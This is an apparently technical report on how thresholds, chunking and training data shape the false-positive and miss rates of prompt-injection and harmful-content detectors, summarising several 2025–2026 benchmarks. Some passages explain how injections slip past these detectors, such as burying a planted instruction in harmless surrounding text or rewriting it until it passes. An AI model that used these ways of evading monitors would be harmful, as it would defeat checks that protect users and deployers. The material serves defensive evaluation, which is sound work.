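| NeuralTrust, TrustGuard | Strict | Permissive |
| Check Point | Paranoid, L4 | Lenient, L1 |
| AWS, filter strength | High | Low |
| Microsoft, severity threshold | Low | High |

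In NeuralTrust's test on toxic text, Bedrock caught 88.1% of the toxic messages when low confidence was enough for a flag, which is how its "high" strength works. Azure caught 3.6% when it flagged only high-severity text. A deployer who picked "high" in both services would therefore block most of these messages with Bedrock and almost none with Azure. Azure's low figure is not necessarily a fault, since an ordinary insult may be toxic without being severe.

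### The risk score in LLM Guard

LLM Guard may not show a deployer the detector's own score. It returns a "risk score" from 0 to 1, which can be mistaken for that score. According to Protect AI's changelog, the prompt-injection check has calculated the risk score from the threshold since version 0.3.2 (November 2023). A later entry mentions a similar calculation for the bias check.

The changelog doesn't give the formula. A simple formula of this type, invented here for illustration, would return 0 for any message at or below the threshold and otherwise measure how far the message is above it:

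risk score = (detector's score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

| Detector's score | Risk score at a threshold of 0.5 | Risk score at a threshold of 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

With this formula, changing the threshold would change the reported risk of a message whose detector score stayed the same. LLM Guard's actual calculation apparently discarded even more information, because Gakh and Bahsi got only 0.0 and 1.0 from version 0.3.15. A deployer who logged those results could not distinguish a message just below the threshold from one the detector scored as entirely harmless, and so could not work out from the logs what a different threshold would have done. Gakh and Bahsi could compare thresholds in Vigil because it applied them to the detector's own score.

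Version 0.3.16, the last release, introduced new logic for the risk score, which the maintainers marked as a breaking change. An application that sends an alert whenever the risk score exceeds 0.7 might send more or fewer alerts after the upgrade, even with the same detector and threshold.

### Long messages get more than one score

Most of these classifiers accept only about 512 tokens at a time, or somewhat under 400 English words. A package can truncate a longer message or split it into chunks, and the choice changes the error rates at any given threshold.

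If the package cuts the text to its first 512 tokens, an injection further down gets no score, and no threshold can catch it. In *Long text is systematically not detected*, gabrieleai, a user of Protect AI's detector, reported that it missed injections pasted after a Wikipedia article. The reply partly blamed the length limit and pointed to LLM Guard's ways of truncating text. But gabrieleai's example is under 300 words, so it would probably fit within the limit. The harmless text may have outweighed the single malicious sentence in the overall score.

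Splitting avoids the blind spot but increases false positives. Any-guardrail's *SusFactor* wrapper divides long text into chunks of 510 tokens, each overlapping the previous one by 50. It scores every chunk, returns the highest score and flags the whole message if any chunk reaches the threshold. A harmless message therefore has to pass once for every chunk. If each chunk has a false-positive rate of f and the errors are independent, the rate for a message of n chunks is

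1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 1% and there are 20 chunks, this is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The last column of the table uses 9%, the false-positive rate that 0DIN reports for SusFactor at its default threshold.

| Chunks | Longest message, in tokens | False-positive rate if f is 1% | False-positive rate if f is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | 1% | 9% |
| 5 | 2,350 | 5% | 38% |
| 10 | 4,650 | 10% | 61% |
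| 20 | 9,250 | 18% | 85% |

The real rates are probably lower, because errors within a document tend to cluster. An article about prompt injection might trigger a flag in most of its chunks, while a recipe might trigger none. If errors always occurred in every chunk of a message or in none, the rate would stay at 1% or 9% regardless of the message's length. 0DIN's 9% also comes from tests on prompts, and chunks from the middle of a report may have a different error rate.

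The gain in detection is much smaller. Suppose an attack sits in one of 20 chunks and the detector catches it 90% of the time. False alarms in the other 19 chunks raise the chance of a flag only to about 92%, again assuming errors are independent. To bring the false-positive rate for the whole message back to 1%, the deployer would need a threshold that flags only about one harmless chunk in 2,000. For SusFactor, that would presumably mean a threshold very close to 1 and many more missed attacks.

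LLM Guard offers this choice through its match type setting. The example in Protect AI's documentation uses "full", which scores the text as a whole. Since January 2024, deployers have also been able to match by sentence, which the changelog describes as more accurate but slower. If one suspicious sentence is enough to flag a text, a 20-sentence email has 20 chances to trigger a false alarm. The documentation suggests changing the match type for longer prompts but doesn't mention changing the threshold too.

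The amount of overlap between chunks also affects the false-positive rate. F5 uses 512-token chunks by default and repeats half of each chunk in the next, so a 9,250-token message produces 36 chunks, compared with 20 in the SusFactor wrapper. Overlapping chunks share text, so the extra ones add less risk than the formula implies. But F5 also lets deployers reduce the chunk size to as little as 32 tokens, and discusses this setting mainly in terms of speed, memory and lost context. A deployer who reduced it to save memory could raise the false-positive rate without changing the threshold.

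Even two versions of the same detector can score the same prompt differently. 0DIN's hosted version of SusFactor splits long text into chunks, but 0DIN does not publish the chunk sizes, so the score for a very long message may differ from the wrapper's. 0DIN's sample code for testing thresholds locally cuts every prompt at 512 tokens. A deployer who chose a threshold with that code and then switched to the hosted version would probably see more flags on long prompts than they expected from the test. 0DIN advises deployers with long prompts to test on the version they will use.

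NeuralTrust's product scores each user turn in a request separately and uses the highest score, so an attack in an earlier turn still gets the request blocked when the latest message is harmless. But if the check wrongly flags a user's third message and the application keeps sending the full history, every later request in that conversation will also be blocked.

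## How many false positives and missed attacks do default thresholds produce?

Prompt-injection detectors in AI agents vary enormously in how many false positives they produce and how many attacks they miss, as Liu's October 2026 test of fifteen detectors showed. Anyone can download these detectors, some after accepting a licence. They include the most popular ones on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and several released in 2026 for use with agents. Liu ran each one as its documentation describes.

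### Replaying an agent's tool calls

To count false positives, Liu used harmless text from two sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and τ-bench covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both include the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded the tools' outputs, which were all harmless because the data contained no attacks. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

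To create attacks, Liu planted instructions in the parts of the AgentDojo data that an outsider could write, such as the description of a calendar event, and ran the same calls again. Liu labelled an output as an attack if it differed from its clean version, and as harmless otherwise. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the planted text, but AgentDojo changes the line breaks in longer text, so the search labelled every output with one type of attack as harmless. If a detector had caught those attacks, they would have been counted as false positives.

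τ-bench has no attacks of its own. Liu added some to the names of products, which a seller on an online marketplace could write, using instructions from a third research collection called InjecAgent.

### Harmless outputs flagged at 0.5

The table shows the percentage of harmless text that each detector flagged at its default threshold. "Ordinary text" means 7,504 passages from software documentation, business emails and educational web pages. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags at least one of the task's harmless outputs.

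| Detector | Ordinary text | AgentDojo outputs | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench outputs | τ-bench tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 1.6% | 12.1% | 34.0% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
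| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.3% | 3.5% | 12.4% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| TestSavant | 3.8% | 3.2% | 10.3% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Sentinel v2 | 17.2% | 2.1% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
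| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

Liu left out two further detectors, from deepset and fmops, because they flagged every passage of software documentation. The fmops model also flagged some plain sentences like "The weather is nice today." LLM Guard's maintainers used models from JasperLS and deepset in autumn 2023, so deployers may well have received detectors this indiscriminate as defaults.

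The share of tasks stopped is much higher than the share of outputs flagged because an agent reads several outputs per task, an average of 3.5 in AgentDojo. If ProtectAI v2 flagged each output independently with a probability of 30.1%, it would stop about 71% of tasks, close to the 69.1% that Liu found. The same calculation for PIGuard gives about 70%, well above the actual 59.8%, so its errors must cluster in certain tasks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged only two outputs (0.6%), in two of the 97 tasks.

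In one of the banking tasks, the agent has to change the user's password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a record with a single field containing "Password updated." PIGuard scores this output 1.00. If the application drops the output, the agent never receives the confirmation, although the tool has already changed the password. The agent might then try again, or tell the user that the change failed. PIGuard would still flag this message at a threshold of 0.92 or even 0.99.

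Liu counts such a task as lost whether the application drops the output or stops to ask a person. This may slightly overstate the losses, because an agent that misses one confirmation could still go on to pay the bill. The percentages are also imprecise because there are only 97 tasks. The 95% interval is 60–78% for ProtectAI v2 and 51–70% for PIGuard.

A deployer could easily miss a detector's false positives by testing on the wrong text. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of the web pages and 1.2% of the emails, so it would seem to raise almost no false alarms in a trial on those. Qualifire Sentinel has the opposite pattern, flagging 18.2% of ordinary text and almost no tool outputs. Results on one agent benchmark are a better guide to results on the other, because the detectors rank in a similar order on both, with the clear exception of Prismor.

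The layout of a tool output accounts for part of the difference. AgentDojo returns its data in YAML, which puts a field name before each value. When Liu removed the field names from one set of harmless outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its detection rate hardly changed. Sheltron accepts a label for where a text came from. It flagged 4.4% of the harmless τ-bench outputs when they were labeled "tool result" and 85.6% when they were labeled "other". A deployer who overlooked the label would see about twenty times as many false alarms at the same threshold.

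These rates describe the detectors, and a package may ship a detector with a different threshold. For LLM Guard, which uses ProtectAI v2, the 30.1% applies if the deployer copied the documented threshold of 0.5. At the package's default of 0.92, the rate would be no higher, and probably only a little lower, but Liu did not test that value. Any-guardrail's wrapper for Prompt Guard 2 uses the 0.5 threshold that Liu tested.

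### Attacks missed at 0.5

Liu gives detection figures at the default threshold for only two of the fifteen detectors. The same appendix covers two general-purpose language models that Liu prompted to act as judges. Each judge receives the user's request and the tool output, and decides whether the output is meant to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. The table also includes results on BIPIA, a collection of attacks hidden in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

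| Detector or judge | AgentDojo: harmless flagged | AgentDojo: attacks missed | BIPIA: harmless flagged | BIPIA: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 20.0% | 41.4% | 12.6% | 91.0% |
| PIGuard | 20.0% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 6.7% | 22.5% | 1.4% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 11.8% | 13.0% | 4.8% | 84.1% |

On BIPIA, ProtectAI v2 flagged 12.6% of the harmless texts and 9.0% of the attacks, so a deployer screening similar documents would do better to ignore its flags. Both judges did better than either detector on AgentDojo, but missed more than 80% of the BIPIA attacks. Many of these attacks ask the model to do something harmless and unrelated, or to answer the user's own question in an odd way, while the judges' instructions were mainly about unrequested actions.

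The AgentDojo detection rates also overstate how much the two detectors respond to an attack. Of the 339 outputs, 144 changed when Liu planted the attacks and 195 stayed the same. The harmless outputs in this test are those 195, so PIGuard's false-positive rate is 20.0% here (39 of 195) and 29.5% in the earlier table (100 of all 339 clean outputs). PIGuard must therefore have flagged 61 of the other 144 outputs (42%) before they contained any attack.

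With the attacks in place, it flagged 73.1% of the records. ProtectAI v2 flagged 44% before the attacks were added and 58.6% after. Many of these flags would have occurred without an attack, because the detectors often react to the records themselves. A flag still blocks the attack, but the agent also loses access to the same calendar or inbox when there is no attack.

### Detection with false positives held at 1%

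For all fifteen detectors, Liu also reports detection with the threshold reset on each benchmark so that the detector flags no more than 1% of that benchmark's harmless texts. These figures show how well a detector could do if a deployer had the data to tune it and could tolerate only very few false alarms, rather than its performance at the default threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
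|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard does so badly on AgentDojo because harmless outputs such as "Password updated" score as high as any attack could.

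These figures also limit how many attacks a detector can catch at its default threshold if it rarely flags harmless outputs. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged no harmless outputs at 0.5, so a threshold that allows 1% false positives would be the same or lower, and would catch at least as many attacks. At 0.5, the model therefore misses at least 39% of the attacks on both agent benchmarks. By the same reasoning, the larger version misses at least 42% on τ-bench, and Qualifire Sentinel misses at least 78% there, despite its low rate in the table of false positives.

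The AgentDojo figures rest on only 195 harmless outputs. One per cent of that is fewer than two, so one or two unusual outputs can determine the threshold. For the Llama judge, which caught 55.3%, Liu gives an interval of 27% to 75% and attributes its width to a few harmless outputs with high scores. *PVDetector* (2026) comes closer to a deployer's situation because it sets the threshold on 100 harmless queries, again for a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and then tests on different ones. But it also sets thresholds this way for the rival detectors that need one, so a deployer can learn little about their defaults from the comparison.

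A detector's score on one benchmark is a poor guide to its score on another. Sheltron scores 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench, while Prismor scores higher on AgentDojo than on τ-bench. Detection also varies by type of attack. PIGuard caught 93% of the BIPIA attacks that ask for a harmless but unrelated task, the first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and none of the other detectors whose results Liu broke down by attack type caught more than 20%. These attacks matter even though the task is harmless, because they let a stranger's text control the agent.

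All these attacks come from published collections. An attacker who knew which detector an application used could rewrite an attack until it passed, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds. The false-positive rates depend on the simulated data rather than the attacker. Real web pages and long documents are messier than AgentDojo's records, and the effect of removing the field names suggests that this difference could change the rates a lot.

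### Why an earlier test favoured PIGuard

In November 2025, Mozilla.ai had judged PIGuard much more favorably. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* used any-guardrail to run ten injection detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables. For harmless examples, it added 11,248 prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of chatbot requests. Mozilla.ai reports precision and detection rates, from which the false-positive rate can be calculated.

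| Detector | Attacks caught in emails | Attacks caught in tables | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | about 26% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | about 6% |
| deepset | 100% | 100% | about 56% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 58% | 4% | about 25% |

Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard was a strong guardrail and also "permissive enough to allow benign prompts through". The second claim looks generous, because PIGuard flagged about one harmless prompt in four, based on its precision (the share of its flags that were correct). These false positives are especially easy to miss in the table test, where precision was 88%, compared with 79% in the email test. Both tests used the same harmless prompts, but the table test had twice as many attacks as harmless prompts, which raised the share of correct flags.

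Liu agrees that PIGuard does very well on BIPIA, where it caught 92.6% of the attacks at its default settings. But Liu disputes that this result can be used to judge how PIGuard performs with agents, and has fairly strong evidence for that view.

First, Mozilla.ai's harmless examples were chat prompts, so the test didn't measure how PIGuard handles harmless tool outputs. The attacks were in emails and tables, so a detector that flagged every email and table and passed every chat prompt would have scored perfectly. At the same threshold of 0.5, PIGuard flags 0.2% of BIPIA's clean documents, about 26% of WildGuardMix's harmless prompts and 29.5% of AgentDojo's outputs, so none of these figures alone represents its false-positive rate.

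Second, PIGuard's developers trained it on BIPIA. Its published training data includes 1,116 BIPIA texts, with the surrounding emails, tables and code. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's data but none from the test half. Testing on the test half is therefore fair by the usual standards, but both halves came from the same process and sit in the same kinds of document, and PIGuard does almost equally well on them. The emails in a deployer's inbox have no such connection to the training data.

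Liu separated the effect of having an attack in the training data from the effect of having the type of text around it. PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. When Liu placed all 62 in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with a new one. Only nine of the attacks were new, so the small difference means little. But if training on an attack were enough to detect it anywhere, PIGuard should have caught far more of the outputs with attacks from its training data.

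The results for Horizon-Labs support the same explanation. It has the highest detection rate on both agent benchmarks, and its developers trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five training sources most likely to contain them. These findings suggest that deployers should look for a detector trained on text similar to their own, although most developers publish too little about their training data to check this.

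### False alarms from single words

PIGuard's developers set out to fix false positives. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Xiaogeng Liu (2024) found that several detectors flagged harmless sentences just because they contained words that are common in attacks. For example, ProtectAI v2 classified a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code as an injection because it contained the word "ignore".

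NotInject is a test set of 339 harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks, built to measure false positives. To choose the words, the researchers compared how often each word appeared in attacks and in harmless prompts, and kept those that were much more typical of attacks. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant words from the list, and three people with security expertise scored the rest. GPT-4o-mini then wrote the sentences, a third of them with one of these words, a third with two and a third with three, and the researchers checked them by hand.

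Li and Liu report accuracy. Every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so the false-positive rate is 100% minus the accuracy. The figures in the last column come from a separate set of attacks.

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| fmops | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a detector | 13.3% | 79.1% |
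| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

The first three caught nearly all the attacks, but they also flagged nearly all the harmless sentences. ProtectAI v2 flagged harmless sentences with trigger words almost as often as it flagged attacks. Li and Liu describe its result as close to random guessing, but this comparison is confusing because a detector that never flagged anything would get every NotInject sentence right.

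InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector. Zhuowen Liu found that it gives the same scores as PIGuard on every text tested, so the two are evidently the same model. To reduce false positives, Li and Liu fed a first version of the model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an attack, so any token the model flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and detection rose slightly.

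This was a real improvement, but the NotInject results probably overstate it. Li and Liu didn't train on NotInject itself, but their new training sentences came from the same language model as the test sentences and followed nearly the same recipe, with one, two or three suspicious words in each. The finished model flags 29.5% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, which look nothing like those sentences.

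Prompt Guard improved much more between versions, although not on every type of text. The second version flags almost no harmless tool outputs, but *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that at the default threshold it caught fewer than half of the injections and flagged 15.2% of harmless texts chosen to resemble attacks. A support bot for a security company would receive many harmless messages like these.

### Detectors for harmful content

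Packages also use detectors for violence, hate, sexual content and similar material. Many recent detectors are language models that write "safe" or "unsafe", so their verdict often takes the place of a threshold. Studies of these detectors usually report recall (the detection rate) and specificity (the share of harmless messages let through). A specificity of 90% means a false-positive rate of 10%.

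In 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared such detectors in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of them. The firm says it did the analysis independently, and it publishes every prompt it used. The 7,232 prompts came from three public collections. One of these, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts with words that often appear in unsafe requests, which makes it a counterpart to NotInject. Artificial Analysis plots recall against specificity for each model and finds the familiar trade-off, with some models catching more harmful prompts than others but also blocking more safe ones.

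Some of Artificial Analysis's results don't show what a deployer gets by default. It ran most of the models with their developers' own instructions, but gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma need a policy that defines what to flag, so it wrote one for each. Its ShieldGemma policy covers more than the four categories that Google, the model's developer, advertises. A narrower policy should produce fewer flags, both correct and incorrect.

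Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 open detectors on 79,331 prompts, 55% of them harmful. They don't report specificity. It can be calculated from the published recall and precision, or from the published shares of correct and incorrect verdicts, but the two methods give different results.

| Detector | Recall | Specificity, from precision | Specificity, from verdict shares |
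|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 84.0% | 54% | 54% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 69% | 61% |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 67% | 59% |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 75% | 64% |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 88% | 74% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 89% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24.9% | 93% | 79% |

The figures calculated from precision are more likely to be right, because they also match the published accuracy. Either way, no detector in the table does well on both measures. Qwen Guard catches the most harmful prompts but blocks nearly half of the safe ones, and gpt-oss-safeguard misses three quarters of the harmful prompts.

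Harsh and colleagues rank the detectors by recall and describe those that flag sparingly as dangerous, because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. That priority is reasonable for a children's service, but their top-ranked detector blocks 46% of safe prompts, which would make it unusable for a general chatbot.

Qwen Guard labels messages as safe, unsafe or "controversial". Harsh and colleagues counted controversial messages as unsafe, which gave a recall of 84.0% and a false-positive rate of 46%. Counting them as safe would have lowered recall to 46.8% and the false-positive rate to about 7%. A maintainer who adds Qwen Guard to a package makes the same choice in a line of code, and it has a bigger effect than most changes to a numerical threshold.

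The false-positive rates also depend on which prompts the researchers count as safe. All the safe prompts in this test are fragments of web text from the RealToxicityPrompts collection. Perspective API, another automated detector, had scored each fragment for toxicity, and Harsh and colleagues treated scores up to 0.5 as safe. Many of the "false positives" may therefore be unpleasant fragments with scores such as 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.3, Qwen Guard's false-positive rate would have been about 25%, even though its verdicts would have been the same.

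At the other extreme, a developer can test on material that hardly anyone would find harmful. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 0.1%, 3% and 6% on three sets of questions about diagrams, academic subjects and scanned documents, which NVIDIA assumes are entirely safe. The same model classifies 85% of XSTest's prompts correctly, but NVIDIA doesn't say how many of the remaining 15% are false positives. Users who ask about medicine, crime or war are likely to see more false positives than the 0.1% rate suggests.

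## Would a better single threshold solve the problem?

A better threshold would improve some packages, but no single value could suit every deployer. The best value depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does, and maintainers know neither. Detectors also score some messages so inaccurately that no usable threshold would classify them correctly.

### What each error costs

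Suppose an application receives h harmless messages for every attack, and a missed attack costs as much as k false positives. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

k × (increase in detection rate) > h × (increase in false-positive rate)

The best threshold is the one at which any change, up or down, would cost more than it saves.

In Gakh and Bahsi's test of ProtectAI v2, the detector in LLM Guard, lowering the threshold from 0.999 to 0.98 raised the detection rate by 1.8 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 3.6. Because the false-positive rate rose twice as much, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if k, the harm of a missed attack relative to a false positive, is more than twice h, the number of benign messages per attack. If one message in ten is an attack, h is 9, and a missed attack has to be more than 18 times as harmful as a false positive. If one message in 500 is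 an attack, h is 499, and it has to be about 1,000 times as harmful.

The rule gives the threshold directly if a detector's scores are accurate probabilities on test data with equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages. On that data, a message with a score of s has odds of s / (1 − s) of being an attack. In real traffic, harmless messages are h times as common as attacks, so the odds are h times lower. Flagging the message makes sense if the odds are above 1/k, which means

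best threshold = h / (h + k)

| Harmless messages per attack (h) | Missed attack costs 10 false positives | 100 false positives | 1,000 false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The best threshold ranges from 0.01 to 0.99 across the table, even though the detector is the same in every cell. A default of 0.5 is right only when k equals h. Few detectors produce scores this accurate, so the table shows how much the best threshold can vary, not which one to choose.

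A maintainer can't know how much harm each kind of error will do in a given deployment, or the base rate of attacks there. A missed attack on a recipe chatbot may only produce a rude reply, while one on an email agent may leak a customer list. A false positive might make a user rephrase a question, or it might stop an agent halfway through a payment. The deployer can at least estimate these harms. The base rate is harder to estimate, because counting attacks requires a reliable way to detect them, and one person with an automated tool can change the rate overnight.

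The rule also treats each message separately, so it understates the risk from repeated attempts. If a check catches 90% of attacks and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Raising the detection rate to 95% lowers that chance only to 40%.

### How many flags are correct

The base rate also determines precision, the share of flags that are correct:

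precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

*PIDS-Bench* reports the precision of one detector at three base rates. The researchers trained the detector themselves, starting from DeBERTa, the Microsoft language model that ProtectAI also used. A detection rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1.3% closely fit the published figures, and the table applies these rates to 100,000 hypothetical messages. Its bottom row shows the share of all messages that the check flags, rightly or wrongly.

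| Harmless messages to attacks | Attacks caught | Harmless messages flagged | Published precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 9,800 of 10,000 | 1,170 of 90,000 | 0.893 |
| 99 to 1 | 980 of 1,000 | 1,287 of 99,000 | 0.431 |
| 999 to 1 | 98 of 100 | 1,299 of 99,900 | 0.070 |

The detector has the same error rates in all three rows, but when attacks are rare, false alarms outnumber them by about 13 to 1.

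How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. If the application refuses flagged messages, it blocks about 1.3% of harmless messages at every base rate, so users would notice no difference between the rows. If a security team reads every flagged message, it would spend nearly all its time on false alarms at the base rate in the last row.

With 999 benign inputs for every attack, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct. Liu compared detection rates at a much looser 1%, where only 9% of flags would be correct even if the detector caught every attack.

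### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

The 1.3% applies to ordinary prompts. *PIDS-Bench* also includes 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and prompt injection. The researchers picked 872 by topic from three public collections of conversations and instructions, and wrote the other 600 to be difficult. In one example, a user wants help writing a system prompt for a legal research tool that can resist hijacking. A simple detector based on word frequencies gave this request a score of 0.85.

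At a threshold of 0.5, the DeBERTa detector flagged 38% of these prompts. The researchers then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 on this detector, a smaller one called DistilBERT and the word-frequency detector. No threshold gave any of the detectors both an F1 score of at least 0.95 on ordinary test data and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the 872 prompts from public collections. The lowest false-positive rates with an F1 score of at least 0.95 were 23% for DeBERTa, 24% for the word-frequency detector and 28% for DistilBERT.

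Next, they dropped the F1 requirement and chose the threshold using the labels of all 1,472 difficult prompts, which a deployer would not have. Even then, no threshold brought DeBERTa's false-positive rate down to 5% while catching at least half of the attacks. The lowest rate it reached was 15.5%. (The paper also says that DeBERTa just reached 10%, which is inconsistent unless the two figures come from different training runs.) DistilBERT reached 5% while detecting 78.9% of attacks. A deployer that receives many security-related messages might therefore do better with DistilBERT, although it has a slightly lower F1 score on ordinary prompts.

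Changing the threshold makes little difference for DeBERTa because the model gives few of these prompts an intermediate score. In one training run, 62.8% scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would have reduced the false-positive rate only from about 37% to 32%.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help either. The researchers divided the detector's raw numbers by about two, which made its probabilities more accurate. The false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 stayed exactly the same, because dividing both raw numbers by the same amount doesn't change whether "attack" or "harmless" has the higher one. More generally, a rescaling that keeps the messages in the same order adds no new operating points.

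The threshold with the highest F1 also varied widely between training runs. The researchers trained DeBERTa five times with the same data and settings but different random starting points, and the best thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. The five versions performed almost equally well on ordinary prompts, so these thresholds are a poor guide to how strict each one is. Because scores were bunched at both ends of the scale, nearly any threshold in between gives the same verdicts.

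Adding 419 harmless training examples with security-related wording had a much larger effect, but only on some prompts. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the prompts the researchers had written, but barely changed on the prompts from public collections, from 31.4% to 31.0%. This supports the earlier doubts about PIGuard's improvement on NotInject.

All of these prompts are deliberately difficult. They are fairly close to normal traffic for a coding assistant, but a shop's customer-service bot would rarely receive similar ones.

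### A fixed threshold on changing traffic

A threshold can become outdated when the maintainer updates the model, or when only the traffic changes. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested the second case with ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. For each detector, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of 399 harmless standalone prompts. These thresholds were 0.028 for ProtectAI v2, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 0.021 for the smaller one, all far below the usual default of 0.5. Biswas then applied them unchanged to five sets of text, including the original one.

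Two of the sets contain instructions planted in BIPIA's emails and tables. Some insert scams or misinformation, and the others change how the model answers, for example by making it reply in code, in another language or with emoji. The table gives the share of attacks missed, followed by the share of harmless texts flagged.

| Text | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
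| Standalone injections (used to set the threshold) | 55%, 1% | 53%, 1% | 84%, 1% |
| Scams and misinformation in documents | 65%, 40% | 22%, 15% | 90%, 3% |
| Changes to the model's answers, in documents | 69%, 40% | 69%, 15% | 97%, 3% |
| Jailbreaks | 14%, 1% | 1%, 17% | 8%, 20% |
| NotInject (harmless only) | –, 46% | –, 19% | –, 13% |

A threshold that flags 1% of one kind of harmless text can flag 46% of another. All three detectors were good at catching jailbreaks but missed most of the instructions that change the model's answers.

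The attacks that each detector missed had an average score between about 0.001 and 0.01, which amounts to at least 99% confidence that the messages were safe. Biswas acknowledges that these scores are low partly because of the method, since with a threshold of 0.004, any missed attack must score below 0.004. The finding still matters to a deployer with a default of 0.5, because lowering the threshold to 0.4, or even to 0.05, would not catch any of the attacks that these detectors missed in the table.

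A much lower threshold might catch some of the instructions that change the model's answers, but ProtectAI v2 already flagged 40% of the harmless documents at a threshold of 0.028. Its AUC on these attacks was 0.42, worse than ranking the texts at random. Biswas also reset each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless documents. ProtectAI v2 then missed 99% of the attacks, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 96%, and the smaller one missed all of them.

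One experiment helps explain this. Biswas gave the detectors harmlessly worded instructions, first alone and then inside a document. ProtectAI v2's average score fell from 0.52 to 0.07. To check whether the extra length was responsible, Biswas surrounded the instructions with 600 characters of either ordinary text or meaningless padding. The average score was 0.007 with the ordinary text and 0.60 with the padding. Harmless surrounding text evidently makes ProtectAI v2 more likely to classify the whole input as harmless. This may also explain the missed injections that gabrieleai reported.

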